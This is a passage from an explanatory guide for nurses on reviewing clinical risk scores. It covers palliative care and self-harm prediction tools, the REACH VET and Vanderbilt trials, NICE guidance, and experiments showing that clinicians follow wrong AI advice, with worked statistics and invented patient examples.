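
Having a nurse contact the patient seems to work better than reminding a doctor. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at 15 community clinics in Tennessee with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive cancers. The score used in the trial added up points for palliative care needs and did not estimate mortality, but 32% of the patients died within 24 weeks, so the patients it selected were about as sick as those in Penn's first trial.

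Research staff first checked each chart and removed patients whose scores were based on an incorrect entry, as well as those already in hospice or booked for a palliative visit. At the clinics assigned to the programme, the patient's clinician had 48 hours to opt out and give a reason. Otherwise, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit. Clinicians opted out for only about one patient in ten, most often because they thought the symptoms weren't severe enough. Of the remaining 265 patients, 63% accepted.

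In the programme, 44% of patients had a palliative care visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8% under usual care. Their quality of life didn't measurably improve, though only 78 patients answered the later surveys. Among patients who died, fewer in the programme had cancer drugs in their last two weeks (6 of 92, against 14 of 87 under usual care). The similar death rates, 31% and 33%, give some reassurance that the extra palliative care didn't shorten lives, but a trial of this size could miss a modest difference.

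In some health systems, a nurse reviews a patient's mortality score before the doctor gets a message about it. According to CAPC's *Proactive Identification of Palliative Care Patients*, a palliative care nurse at Mayo Clinic reviews the score and decides whether to message the attending physician, who decides whether to sign the consultation order. At Atrius Health, a nurse also reviews the patients with high scores, but the patient's own doctor has two weeks to object before the team approaches the patient. Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* reports the companies' figures from an earlier trial of the Mayo tool, which were 44% more timely referrals and 25% fewer readmissions within 60 days. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show how much the nurse's review contributed.

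Nurses can also lead end-of-life conversations without a score. *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care for Adults* describes a trial of 672 patients in which 45% of those who got nurse-led palliative care had an end-of-life conversation, compared with 15% of the others. The trial differed from Penn's in its patients and in how it counted conversations, but the result suggests that having a nurse with time for the conversation may matter more than having the list.

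Poco and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, most of them from the United States, and found that the odds of a recorded conversation roughly tripled when clinicians received prompts. In the randomized trials, none of which had a low risk of bias, the odds roughly doubled. Palliative care referrals rose in only 5 of the 19 studies that measured them. Most studies counted notes in the record, which can't show whether the patient felt heard.

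Larger trials are testing effects on patients. Penn's Palliative Connect trial asks hospital clinicians to make an active choice about palliative care and measures how many days patients spend out of hospital over six months. It enrolled 18,884 patients and was due to finish in May 2026, according to Tundra Space's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge*. Syfrah lists a trial across 48 hospitals that will enrol over 78,000 patients with at least a 70% risk of dying within a year.

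### When a wrong prediction comes true

The earlier example of Mrs Hall showed how good treatment can make a correct warning look false. But if staff give less treatment to patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of them die, and the score looks accurate.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it builds a score that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only patients with the better outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the people it helped most. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

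| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| AUROC of the score | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people have died, and the AUROC has risen. The new policy widened the gap between the groups, so the score now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified case with one yes-or-no feature. If a treatment helps everyone, and a hospital that used to give it to everyone restricts it to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUROC stays the same or rises.

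A calibration check would show a mismatch at first, since the score predicted 40% survival for the fast-growing group and only 20% survived. Retraining the formula on the new records removes that mismatch. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a transplant patient with severe lung failure and a predicted survival of 9%. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. He doesn't get it and dies, as do others like him. The retrained formula then predicts 0% survival for such patients, even if ECMO has improved.

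*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest whose doctors and family stop life support because his outlook is poor. The decision may well be reasonable, but after he dies, nobody can check whether the prognosis was right for him.

These arguments and worked examples don't show how often hospitals cause this harm. The danger is also much smaller when a score only prompts a conversation. A well-informed patient who declines chemotherapy may die sooner, which makes the score look right, but he has made his own choice. The harm comes when staff withhold care he would have wanted and could have benefited from. The accuracy figures look the same in both cases.

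### The review

The reviewer may be a ward nurse or a palliative care nurse. She should:

1. Confirm the diagnosis and how the patient has been over recent months.
2. Look for an existing care plan and check that it is still right.
3. Ask the team whether they would be surprised if the patient died in the period the score covers.
4. Decide who should speak with the patient, and find out whether the patient wants to talk.
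5. Keep the number from becoming a reason to limit treatment.

Mr Lewis's score of 40% is above his hospital's threshold of 30%. The main factors behind it include cancer that has spread to the liver. His nurse finds that a doctor entered this as the reason for a scan, and that the scan showed a harmless cyst. Once the doctor corrects the entry, the score falls to 26% and the software drops him from the list of patients to talk to about end-of-life care. But the nurse keeps him on the list because he has lost nine kilograms since the spring, this is his third admission of the year, and he can't manage the stairs and now sleeps in a chair.

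His record contains a care plan from two years ago that names his wife, who died last winter, as the person to speak for him. The software might count this plan as complete and stop prompting, so the nurse has to read it.

In *‘It’s given us the opportunity’*, clinicians at two NHS hospitals used the third step without any software. They chose patients by asking themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died in the next 12 months. For Mr Lewis, the period should be six months, to match the score. The nurse asks his doctor before mentioning the score, so that it doesn't influence the answer. The doctor says he wouldn't be surprised. If he had said he would be, they would have looked for something that one of them or the software had missed. When the score is low but the team wouldn't be surprised if the patient died, they should still offer the conversation.

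The person who speaks with Mr Lewis should know his illness well enough to answer questions and be trained in end-of-life conversations. That could be a doctor or a specialist nurse. His chest doctor, who has known him for six years, agrees to do it. At the NHS hospitals, patients got an information sheet first, could decline or bring a relative, and had a 30-minute appointment. Mr Lewis wants his daughter there, so they wait until Thursday. The doctor starts by asking what he understands and how much he wants to know, rather than by giving him the computer's percentage.

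The last step depends largely on what staff write down. A note such as "six-month mortality 40%, not for intensive care" gives the score as the reason for withholding intensive care, and a doctor who has never met Mr Lewis may act on it at night. *Medical futility and its challenges* concludes that severity scores for critically ill patients can inform decisions about continuing treatment but shouldn't determine them, partly because they leave out what the patient wants. It adds that very sick people are more willing than healthy people to accept treatment with a small chance of success.

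Hospitals can also have a financial incentive to refer more patients to hospice. Fierce Healthcare's *Mass General Brigham pilot AI helped optimize palliative care utilization* reports that Mass General Brigham estimated possible savings of $411,825 a year from 15 additional hospice referrals at one hospital. Those referrals may still be appropriate, since many patients enter hospice too late. But if a hospital sets its reviewers a referral target, they have a reason to accept doubtful scores.

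Mr Lewis tells his doctor that he would accept a ventilator for a week or two if she thought he could get home again, but that he doesn't want to live in a nursing home on a feeding tube. He names his daughter to speak for him. The doctor records his words, the date and who was present, but not the score. His observations stay on the same schedule, and if a deterioration alert comes that night, his nurse responds as she would for any other patient who wants intensive care.

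## Reviewing a self-harm score

Self-harm scores are the most tightly restricted of the five kinds. Mr Lewis's nurse could use a mortality score as a reason to offer him a conversation, but England's national guidance tells staff not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. In the United States, however, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs such a score on about six million patients every month.

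A reviewer should first find out which event the score predicts. The VA's original model predicts death by suicide, while others predict suicide attempts or any self-harm that leads to hospital treatment. Deaths are much rarer than the other events, which changes how often the flags are right.

### The arithmetic of a rare event

Suppose a hospital scores 10,000 patients, 50 of whom later harm themselves. The score has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%.

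| | Later self-harmed | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 498 | 523 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,452 | 9,477 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The score has a PPV of about 5%, or 20 false flags for each true one, and it misses 25 of the 50 people it was meant to find. For half the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, it could wrongly flag only 25 of the other 9,950 patients, a specificity of 99.75%.

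A flagged patient is nearly ten times as likely to self-harm as the average patient, but that is still only 1 in 21.

The same score looks much better in a group where self-harm is common. The table applies the score to yearly rates from the review by Spittal, Guo and colleagues, described below.

| Event within a year | Number per 10,000 people | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 1 | 0.1% |
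| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 50 | 5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 200 | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 650 | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 1,600 | 66% |

In the last row, two in three flags are correct, but the score misses 800 people. About 1 in 11 of the unflagged patients would harm themselves again within the year, so they can't reasonably be called low risk. Staff also need to know about the next few days or weeks more than the next year. Repeat self-harm is rarer over a shorter period, so the PPV is lower.

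### The evidence on machine learning

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. Cohort studies follow a whole group of patients, while case-control studies compare people who self-harmed with others chosen because they had not.

| Event and type of study | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
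|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

The cohort results are more reliable than the case-control results. Case-control studies can make a score look better than it is, because it is easier to tell patients in crisis from healthy volunteers than to identify the few distressed patients in a clinic who will self-harm. In the cohort studies, the scores missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die.

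The specificity is about 95% partly because, when a study reported several thresholds, the reviewers used the one that flags the top 5% of patients.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the scores are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who gets treatment, and no better than older questionnaires. The second conclusion is less certain because it compares their results with those of earlier reviews, which covered other patients. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. A reviewer should ignore the paper's figures for how often unflagged patients avoid self-harm (90% and 96%), because at the paper's own yearly rate of 2.1%, the figure would be 98% for a score that flagged nobody.

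### Harm from a high score and from a low one

Staff have traditionally responded to a high-risk label with psychiatric admission, close observation by a nurse or more intensive supervision after discharge. In the worked example, 498 people who would not have harmed themselves could face these measures. A patient may lose her privacy, miss work or be separated from her children, and staff who later read the label in her record may treat her warily.

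Restrictions can also make patients less willing to talk. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, warns that fear of being sent to hospital often stops people from disclosing suicidal feelings. A patient who lost her freedom because she answered honestly has a reason to say less next time, and staff would then miss information that isn't in her records.

A low score can lead staff to shorten an assessment, discharge someone early or give less weight to a relative's concern. According to NHS England, about 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day, five of them in contact with mental health services. Staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. One parent who contributed to the guidance said their son was rated low risk in an assessment of three checklist questions the day before he died.

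The four-in-five figure alone can't prove that prediction doesn't work, although NHS England treats it as proof. If staff rate 95% of patients as low risk, most deaths can be in that group even when the ratings are informative. If four-fifths of deaths were among that 95%, the remaining patients would still be nearly five times as likely to die as those rated low risk. The figure does show that staff shouldn't be less careful with a patient because of a low rating.

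### What England's guidance tells staff

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published its self-harm guideline in 2022. As NHS England quotes it, staff should not use risk assessment tools and scales to:

- predict future suicide or repeated self-harm
- decide who should be offered treatment
- decide who should be discharged

The guideline also rules out sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for any of these purposes. The assessment should instead focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe, immediately and in the long term. The guideline isn't law, but NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) says professionals are expected to take the recommendations fully into account, alongside each patient's needs and preferences.

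NHS England's guidance is more strongly worded, calling fixed risk categories "unacceptable", and applies to all mental health practitioners, in and out of hospital. Its main reason, apart from the missed deaths, is that suicidal impulses can shift within minutes. Many people who act on them had no plan to do so shortly beforehand, so even a correct assessment made in the morning may be useless by evening. The guidance also says that a risk category does not protect staff from liability. A coroner who finds that a service still sorts patients this way can issue a formal report calling for action to prevent future deaths.

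The Royal College of Nursing endorses the guidance, as does the Royal College of Psychiatrists, in *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025). Some supporters overstate the statistics, however. A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) says that a PPV below 5% means the tools are wrong more than 95% of the time. That error rate applies to the patients the tools flag, not to all the patients they classify.

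### The case for prediction

Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE drew firm conclusions from very little evidence. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 systematic review, counts just two studies in the evidence NICE used. This is a fair criticism of how NICE reached its recommendation, but Spittal and colleagues' much larger review has since supported the recommendation itself.

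In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) object to judging scores by their positive predictive value and to splitting patients into high and low risk. They prefer to give a probability and choose a threshold that suits the action. A 5% chance of self-harm within a year would be a poor reason to keep someone in hospital against her will, but a good reason to ask how she is coping.

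Their argument leaves out the patients a score misses. A nurse who reads a probability of "0.3%" beside a patient's name may feel reassured and stop asking questions, just as she would if she read the label "low".

### REACH VET

The VA's REACH VET programme began in 2017. Each month, software flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide. A coordinator passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who re-examine each patient's treatment, get in touch and offer more help, such as a safety plan. By December 2018, clinicians had tried to contact 86% of newly flagged patients and reached 71% of those they tried.

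In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) calculated the original model's accuracy over five months of 2018.

| Monthly average | Suicide | Suicide or attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Events among all 6.3 million patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Events among the 6,276 flagged | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.05% | 5.2% |
| Share of events among unflagged patients | 98.1% | 85.5% |

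The positive predictive value for suicide would have been under 3% even if everyone who died had been among the 6,276 flagged patients. It is more worrying that 98% of the deaths were among patients the model did not flag. A programme that reaches so few of the people who die can hardly lower the overall suicide rate, however good its outreach is.

The programme may still help the people it reaches. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, took the change in flagged patients, subtracted the change in patients just below the cut-off, and then subtracted the same difference calculated for the period before the programme existed. Comparing patients only before and after they were flagged wouldn't have isolated the programme's effect, because people tend to be flagged at their worst and many then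 improve anyway.

On that measure, flagged patients completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. The share with a new safety plan rose by about 8 percentage points, and the share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by about 5. Without adjustment for age and sex, those figures were 4 and 2 points. It is odd that two such basic adjustments double the effect, so the smaller figures are safer to quote. Trends in recorded attempts also differed between the groups before anyone was flagged, which further weakens the finding on suicide attempts.

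Neither this study nor a longer one showed that the programme reduced deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and estimated that the programme lowered the suicide rate by 8%, with a plausible range from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculate that a study would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. The programme could therefore be preventing some deaths or none.

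All these results concern the original model. The VA introduced a second version in 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says this version uses 650 predictors and identifies more cases. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version adds military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and drops race and ethnicity. Critics had faulted the first version for giving more weight to being a white man than to risks that mainly affect women.

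The VA doesn't use the score to turn anyone away. In Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025), VA official Evan Carey says that a person reviews each flag before deciding on outreach, and that veterans can get care without being flagged.

### Vanderbilt's trial of two kinds of alert

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested a different use at three kinds of neurology clinic in Tennessee, reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*. Some neurological diseases raise the risk of suicide, but the clinics didn't routinely ask patients about it. As each patient checked in, software estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to either a pop-up alert that interrupted the clinician or a note in the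 patient's summary panel. Of the 7,732 visits, 8% reached this threshold.

| | Pop-up alert (289 visits) | Quiet note (307 visits) | Same clinics a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess the patient | 42% | 4% | Not measured |
| Record contains an assessment | 22% | 4% | 8% |

The pop-up was clearly better than the quiet note at getting clinicians to act. The paper reports an 18-fold higher rate, but that figure compares odds; the rate was about 11 times higher. Nearly half of the clinicians who clicked to say they would assess the patient recorded no assessment. The quiet note seems to have had no benefit, since fewer records contained an assessment than in the year before.

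The trial can't show whether the questions helped anyone, because the records contain no suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group during the following 30 days. That should make a reviewer suspicious of the score, since its average predicted risk of about 3.4% implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some people may have gone to other hospitals, but the score probably overestimated risk in these clinics by a wide margin.

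An earlier test of the same model showed that its accuracy depended on the setting. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.84 across the whole health system but 0.63 among psychiatric inpatients, for whom staff might most want to use the model.

A pop-up on 8% of visits also adds to alert fatigue. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger trial in three American health systems that will test whether a score used in mental health clinics reduces suicide attempts.

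### Offering a conversation or rationing care

The English and American practices conflict less once the uses of a score are separated.

| What the score decides | If it is wrongly high | If it is wrongly low |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask, in a clinic that rarely asks | The patient answers some personal questions | The patient gets the same care as before |
| Who gets an extra call on top of ordinary care | The patient gets a call she didn't need | The patient still has ordinary care |
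| Who gets an assessment or treatment | Someone else may lose the place | Staff turn away a person who needs help |
| Who is admitted or closely observed | The patient loses freedom for no reason | Staff relax when they shouldn't |

The first two uses can be reasonable because a mistake does little harm and a nurse or doctor talks to the patient before anything changes. If a conversation takes half an hour, talking to the 523 flagged patients in the worked example would take about 260 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for all 10,000. A neurology clinic that can't talk to everyone may do some good by starting with the flagged patients, as long as staff don't assume that patients without a flag are safe.

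A score offers no such saving for people who have just come to hospital after self-harm, because all of them should get a full assessment. Using a score to select among them could only take an assessment away from someone. NICE wrote its instruction for this group.

The best argument for using scores to ration therapy is that therapy is scarce. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a score with 95% specificity could make a follow-up programme cost-effective if its sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it was at least 36%. Many of the scores they reviewed would meet these thresholds. But rationing by score can be cost-effective overall and still deny treatment to most of the people who will self-harm, and, as with readmission, a high score doesn't show that help would work. Staff who must choose whom to treat should base the decision on what each patient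 needs, wants and could benefit from, which they can only learn by talking to the patient.

### The review

Because the assessment goes ahead whatever the score, the nurse isn't deciding whether the number is right. She should:

1. Deal with any immediate danger, then find somewhere private.
2. Read earlier notes and any existing safety plan.
3. Ask openly about suicidal thoughts and what has been happening.
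4. Work out with the patient what makes things worse and what helps.
5. Agree on a safety plan, and on whom to involve.
6. Record the conversation in words, and set a time to talk again.

A ward nurse can begin this conversation with any patient. After self-harm, a mental health professional should carry out the full assessment. If the patient may be in danger now, the nurse stays with them and gets urgent help.

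Mr Ellis, an invented patient, is 46 and in the emergency department after harming himself. His score is in the lowest band, mainly because he hasn't seen a doctor for six years and his record is almost empty. His nurse asks the mental health team to see him, as she would for anyone in his position, and doesn't mention the score. NHS England advises staff to state their concern plainly and say how urgent it is, so she tells the team she is very worried about his safety tonight.

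While they wait, she takes him to a quiet room and explains that what he says is confidential unless his life or someone else's is at risk. She asks what thoughts he has had about suicide. Asking doesn't put the idea into someone's head, and many people are relieved to be asked. She avoids questions such as "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", which invite a no. If he did say no, she wouldn't treat the matter as settled, since shame or fear can lead people to deny suicidal thoughts.

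Mr Ellis says that his marriage ended in the spring and that Sunday evenings, after his children leave, are the worst. Talking to his sister helps. The mental health nurse assessing him uses this to write a safety plan with him. The plan lists signs that he is getting worse, things he can do by himself, people and places that distract him, people he can ask for help, how to reach a crisis line or his care team, and how to make his home safer. He agrees that his sister should have a copy. The team books a call for Monday morning because he will have to rely on the plan on Sunday.

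A conversation about a high score needs the same privacy. Ms Novak, also invented, is in hospital with asthma, and the software has flagged her because of an old diagnosis of depression and four emergency visits, all for asthma. Her nurse waits until the visitors have gone, then says that something in her record might be a reason to ask how she has been feeling. The nurse should be honest about the reason, because an unexplained approach can unsettle people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a 2026 study of a mental health chatbot, people were glad but surprised that a clinician had contacted them, and several wanted clearer warning.

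Ms Novak says she was depressed after her daughter was born, has had no suicidal thoughts since, and is mostly worried about missing work. Her nurse hears nothing that contradicts this, asks whether she would like any support, and tells her whom to call if things change. The nurse doesn't order closer observation or move Ms Novak to a different room. She writes what they discussed and what Ms Novak wanted in the notes, and leaves out the words "high risk".

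## How reviewers come to follow a wrong score

Mr Doyle's nurse doubted a breathing rate of 41 and counted again. Mrs Abbott's nurse called a doctor even though the score was 0. Nurse review protects patients only if nurses reliably question readings and scores in this way, and experiments suggest that many clinicians would not. They often follow a computer's wrong advice even when the evidence against it is on the same screen.

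### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as one in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice.

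| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Acting on a wrong alert (commission) | A nurse sees Mr Doyle chatting over lunch, but asks for emergency treatment because the chart says he is taking 41 breaths a minute |
| Failing to act because no alert came (omission) | A nurse notices that Mrs Abbott is pale and clammy, reads the score of 0 and moves on to the next patient |
| Rejecting a correct alert | After a run of false alarms, a nurse dismisses an alert about Mrs Hall without going to see her |

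A nurse makes a commission error if she responds to a false alarm, finds the patient well, and still believes the score. Going to the bedside to check is not a commission error. She loses ten minutes, but any alert system will cause some unnecessary checks.

Omission errors are harder to notice because the software keeps no record of an alert it didn't send. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical software, treats this error separately and calls it "AI Omission Trust". The term means taking a low score or a missing alert as active reassurance, whether or not the clinician knows how often the score misses patients.

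Low scores are easy to trust in this way because they are usually right. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 864 of the 880 unflagged patients stayed well. A nurse who accepted every low score would meet a wrong one only about once in every 55 unflagged patients.

### Nursing students and nurses watching intensive care patients

Engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran the most relevant experiment for nurses and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

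Each participant reviewed ten past patients in a remote-monitoring exercise and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, the software added one of the following:

- nothing
- a prediction, as a percentage, that the patient would soon need emergency care
- annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
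- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without help when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who didn't.

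The percentages appear to describe changes in the gap between participants' ratings of the two groups of patients, which would explain how performance could get 120% worse. Suppose that, without help, participants rated emergency patients 7 on average and the others 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so participants would be slightly more worried about the patients who were fine.

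AI Frontiers describes some of these patients as hard for the algorithm but easy for nurses to judge without it. When participants saw a misleading prediction beside these cases, they consistently rated emergencies as non-emergencies and vice versa. They could not reliably tell which predictions were wrong, though the researchers' further analysis suggests that they were still trying and had not handed the decision to the computer.

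Permission to override a score won't help a nurse who can't tell that the score is wrong. This is a problem for any policy that relies on nurses to reject bad scores.

Such software could still improve performance on average. Suppose every prediction matched one of those extremes, producing either a gain of about 60% or a loss of about 108%. Average performance would fall only if more than about a third of the predictions were misleading. But the patients with misleading predictions would bear all of the harm, which is why the researchers object to judging software by its average effect.

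Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced nurses would respond. The participants also had no patient to examine, so they could only compare pieces of information on a display. Even so, they had the vital signs and laboratory results, which are all that some remote nurses have when they screen alerts.

### Nurses and physicians judging wounds

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), a German group, tested 223 qualified physicians and nurses on a narrower task in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*. Participants looked at photographs of wounds and decided whether the surrounding skin had softened from too much moisture. They first worked without help, then with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Each participant made six decisions with the advice, for a total of 1,338.

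The advice was a line of text beside a photograph, and the odds of a correct decision were ten times higher when the advice was correct than when it was incorrect. The abstract describes participants as "ten times more likely" to be correct, but odds are not the same as probability. For example, if 60% of decisions were correct with incorrect advice, the odds would be 1.5 to 1. Ten times those odds is 15 to 1, or 94% correct, which is still a very large difference for such brief advice to make.

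Longer work experience had a much smaller effect, with an odds ratio of 1.89, which would raise the 60% in the same example to about 74%. Skill at judging the wounds unaided had an odds ratio of 2.44. Neither profession nor trust in AI had a clear effect. Overall, the AI made no clear difference to accuracy, because the help from right advice roughly offset the harm from wrong advice.

An earlier study by the group, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), reports the error rate more directly. It analysed responses from 133 nurses and 77 physicians, some of whom may also be in the later paper. Each participant saw six photographs with advice, and half of the advice was wrong. The researchers had told them to expect recommendations, but not that any could be incorrect.

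Nurses agreed with 39% of the wrong advice and physicians with 38%, counting each "not sure" as half an agreement. Some of these answers would have been wrong even without the advice. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, from the same group, reports that clinicians judged 79% of photographs correctly without help, which leaves 21% wrong. If the photographs in the two studies were equally difficult, wrong advice roughly doubled the error rate.

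The 2024 study found that physicians were less likely than nurses to accept wrong advice, by about 9 percentage points after adjustment for training, skill and other differences. The later analysis found no effect of profession. The evidence is too mixed for a hospital to conclude that physicians make safer reviewers.

### Other professions

Experiments on doctors and radiographers support the same conclusion, though they are only indirect evidence about nurses. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues showed photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden (*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, 2025). Rainey, Bond and colleagues gave X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and radiography students (*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 2025).

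In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists received false ratings for some mammograms. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports the results, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the experiment with other studies of physicians.

| Participants | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors and medical students | 83% (67% unaided) | 25% (41% unaided) |
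| Radiographers and radiography students | 63% (49% unaided) | 58% (62% unaided) |
| Radiologists | About 80% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |

All three studies were simulations, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The radiography result is the weakest. The study's AI was right about only 12 of 21 examinations, many participants looked at the X-rays on a phone, and the researchers collected the data in 2021. The fall when the AI's advice was wrong was small and could be due to chance.

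Sánchez grades the evidence that reliance on AI harms diagnosis as a "signal", meaning it comes from single studies or limited designs and still needs confirmation. That grade is fair for any one of these experiments, but together they are more convincing because wrong advice lowered accuracy in several countries and professions.

Hedman and colleagues had the most control over the advice because they invented it. Their AI gave the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and the wrong one for 3. Participants judged all 21 without help, then saw them again in a new order with the AI's percentages. On the three photographs with wrong advice, participants first gave 322 correct answers, then changed 174 of them (54%) to wrong ones.

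People sometimes change an answer just because they look at it again, but that alone can't explain the 54%. When the advice confirmed a correct first answer, fewer than one in ten changed to a wrong one.

Participants were no more cautious when the advice was wrong. Their average confidence on those three photographs was 3.2 out of 6 both before and after they saw the advice. A doctor who felt less sure might have looked up the signs or asked a colleague.

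### Rejecting good advice

The eardrum experiment also shows how much accuracy people lose by ignoring an AI's advice. Participants' accuracy rose from 64% without the AI to 75% with it. But the AI was right 86% of the time, so they would have done better by copying all its answers.

Counting individual decisions, the researchers found that participants gave 1,030 wrong answers after right advice and 585 after wrong advice. The paper's figures don't quite agree, because the 83% accuracy it reports for right advice implies about 790 wrong answers instead of 1,030. With either figure, more mistakes followed right advice than wrong advice, mainly because right advice was six times as common.

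Warning staff against the software could do harm too. Nurses who learned to distrust every score would follow fewer wrong ones, but they would also miss some patients whom a correct alert would have helped. A hospital can't tell from an average trust rating whether nurses distrust the right scores. In the radiography experiment, trust fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale among both students and qualified staff, but the study didn't show that either group got better at spotting bad advice.

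### Explanations

The nursing experiment tested whether showing nurses why a score is high helps them notice when the reason is bad. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the solid red bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away".

Annotations without a prediction also helped when they were right and hurt when they misled, but less in both cases. This makes sense because a mark that draws attention to one reading also draws it away from others.

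In the radiography experiment, the explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray most influenced the AI. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72% when they also saw the AI's diagnosis. Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so the study can't show the effect of the diagnosis alone.

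Jabbour and colleagues reported a similar result in JAMA in 2023. Predictions from a deliberately biased model made hospital clinicians less accurate at diagnosing written cases, and explanations did not correct this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. People may take an explanation as a sign that the recommendation is sound, without checking whether the explanation fits the patient.

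Showing nurses the factors behind a score can still help, despite these results. Mr Doyle's nurse saw on the screen that breathing rate was the main factor, so she counted his breaths and found the typing error. The participants in these experiments could read an explanation but had no way to test it. The list of factors is probably most useful when it leads the nurse to check something outside the software.

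### Does experience protect the reviewer?

Experienced clinicians usually make fewer mistakes when given wrong advice, but they still make many. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists given false ratings were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%, although experienced radiologists can usually read such images well.

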